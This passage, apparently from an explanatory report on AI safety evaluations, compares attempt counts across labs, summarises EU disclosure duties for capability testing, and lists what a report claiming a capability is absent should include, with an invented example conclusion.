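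The number of attempts also differed. OpenAI allowed 12 per challenge in some cybersecurity tests, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. A model with a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it 22% of the time with 12 attempts and 64% of the time with 50. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) identifies such differences in protocols and numbers of attempts as a reason safety results are hard to compare across organisations.

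The EU code requires more disclosure, though mainly to regulators. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model's capabilities and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must update their report when new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what the model can do. They must normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

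### Reporting a negative result

A report that claims a capability is absent should include:

- the exact model version, its provider, its reasoning setting and whether its safeguards were on;
- the complete prompts and solved examples, the number of formats tried and how the evaluators chose them;
- the tools, token limits and number of attempts per item;
- any fine-tuning, with its data, method and formats;
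- the evaluators' expertise, working time and computing budget;
- the stopping rule, and whether they set it before seeing results;
- the score on unseen items with its uncertainty, alongside scores on easy items and for a model known to have the capability;
- the numbers of refusals, unreadable replies and cut-off runs, with some complete failed runs;
- the users whom the claim covers, and the changes that would require a new test.

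The conclusion can then be a single bounded sentence, as in this invented example:

> Four security specialists spent 20 working days trying to get version 2.1 of Model M, with refusals removed, to solve these tasks, using the prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods listed above. The model solved none of 60 unseen tasks in 10 attempts each. The 95% upper limit on its success rate is 5% of such tasks. We therefore do not expect teams with similar skills and resources to do much better unless the model or its tools change.
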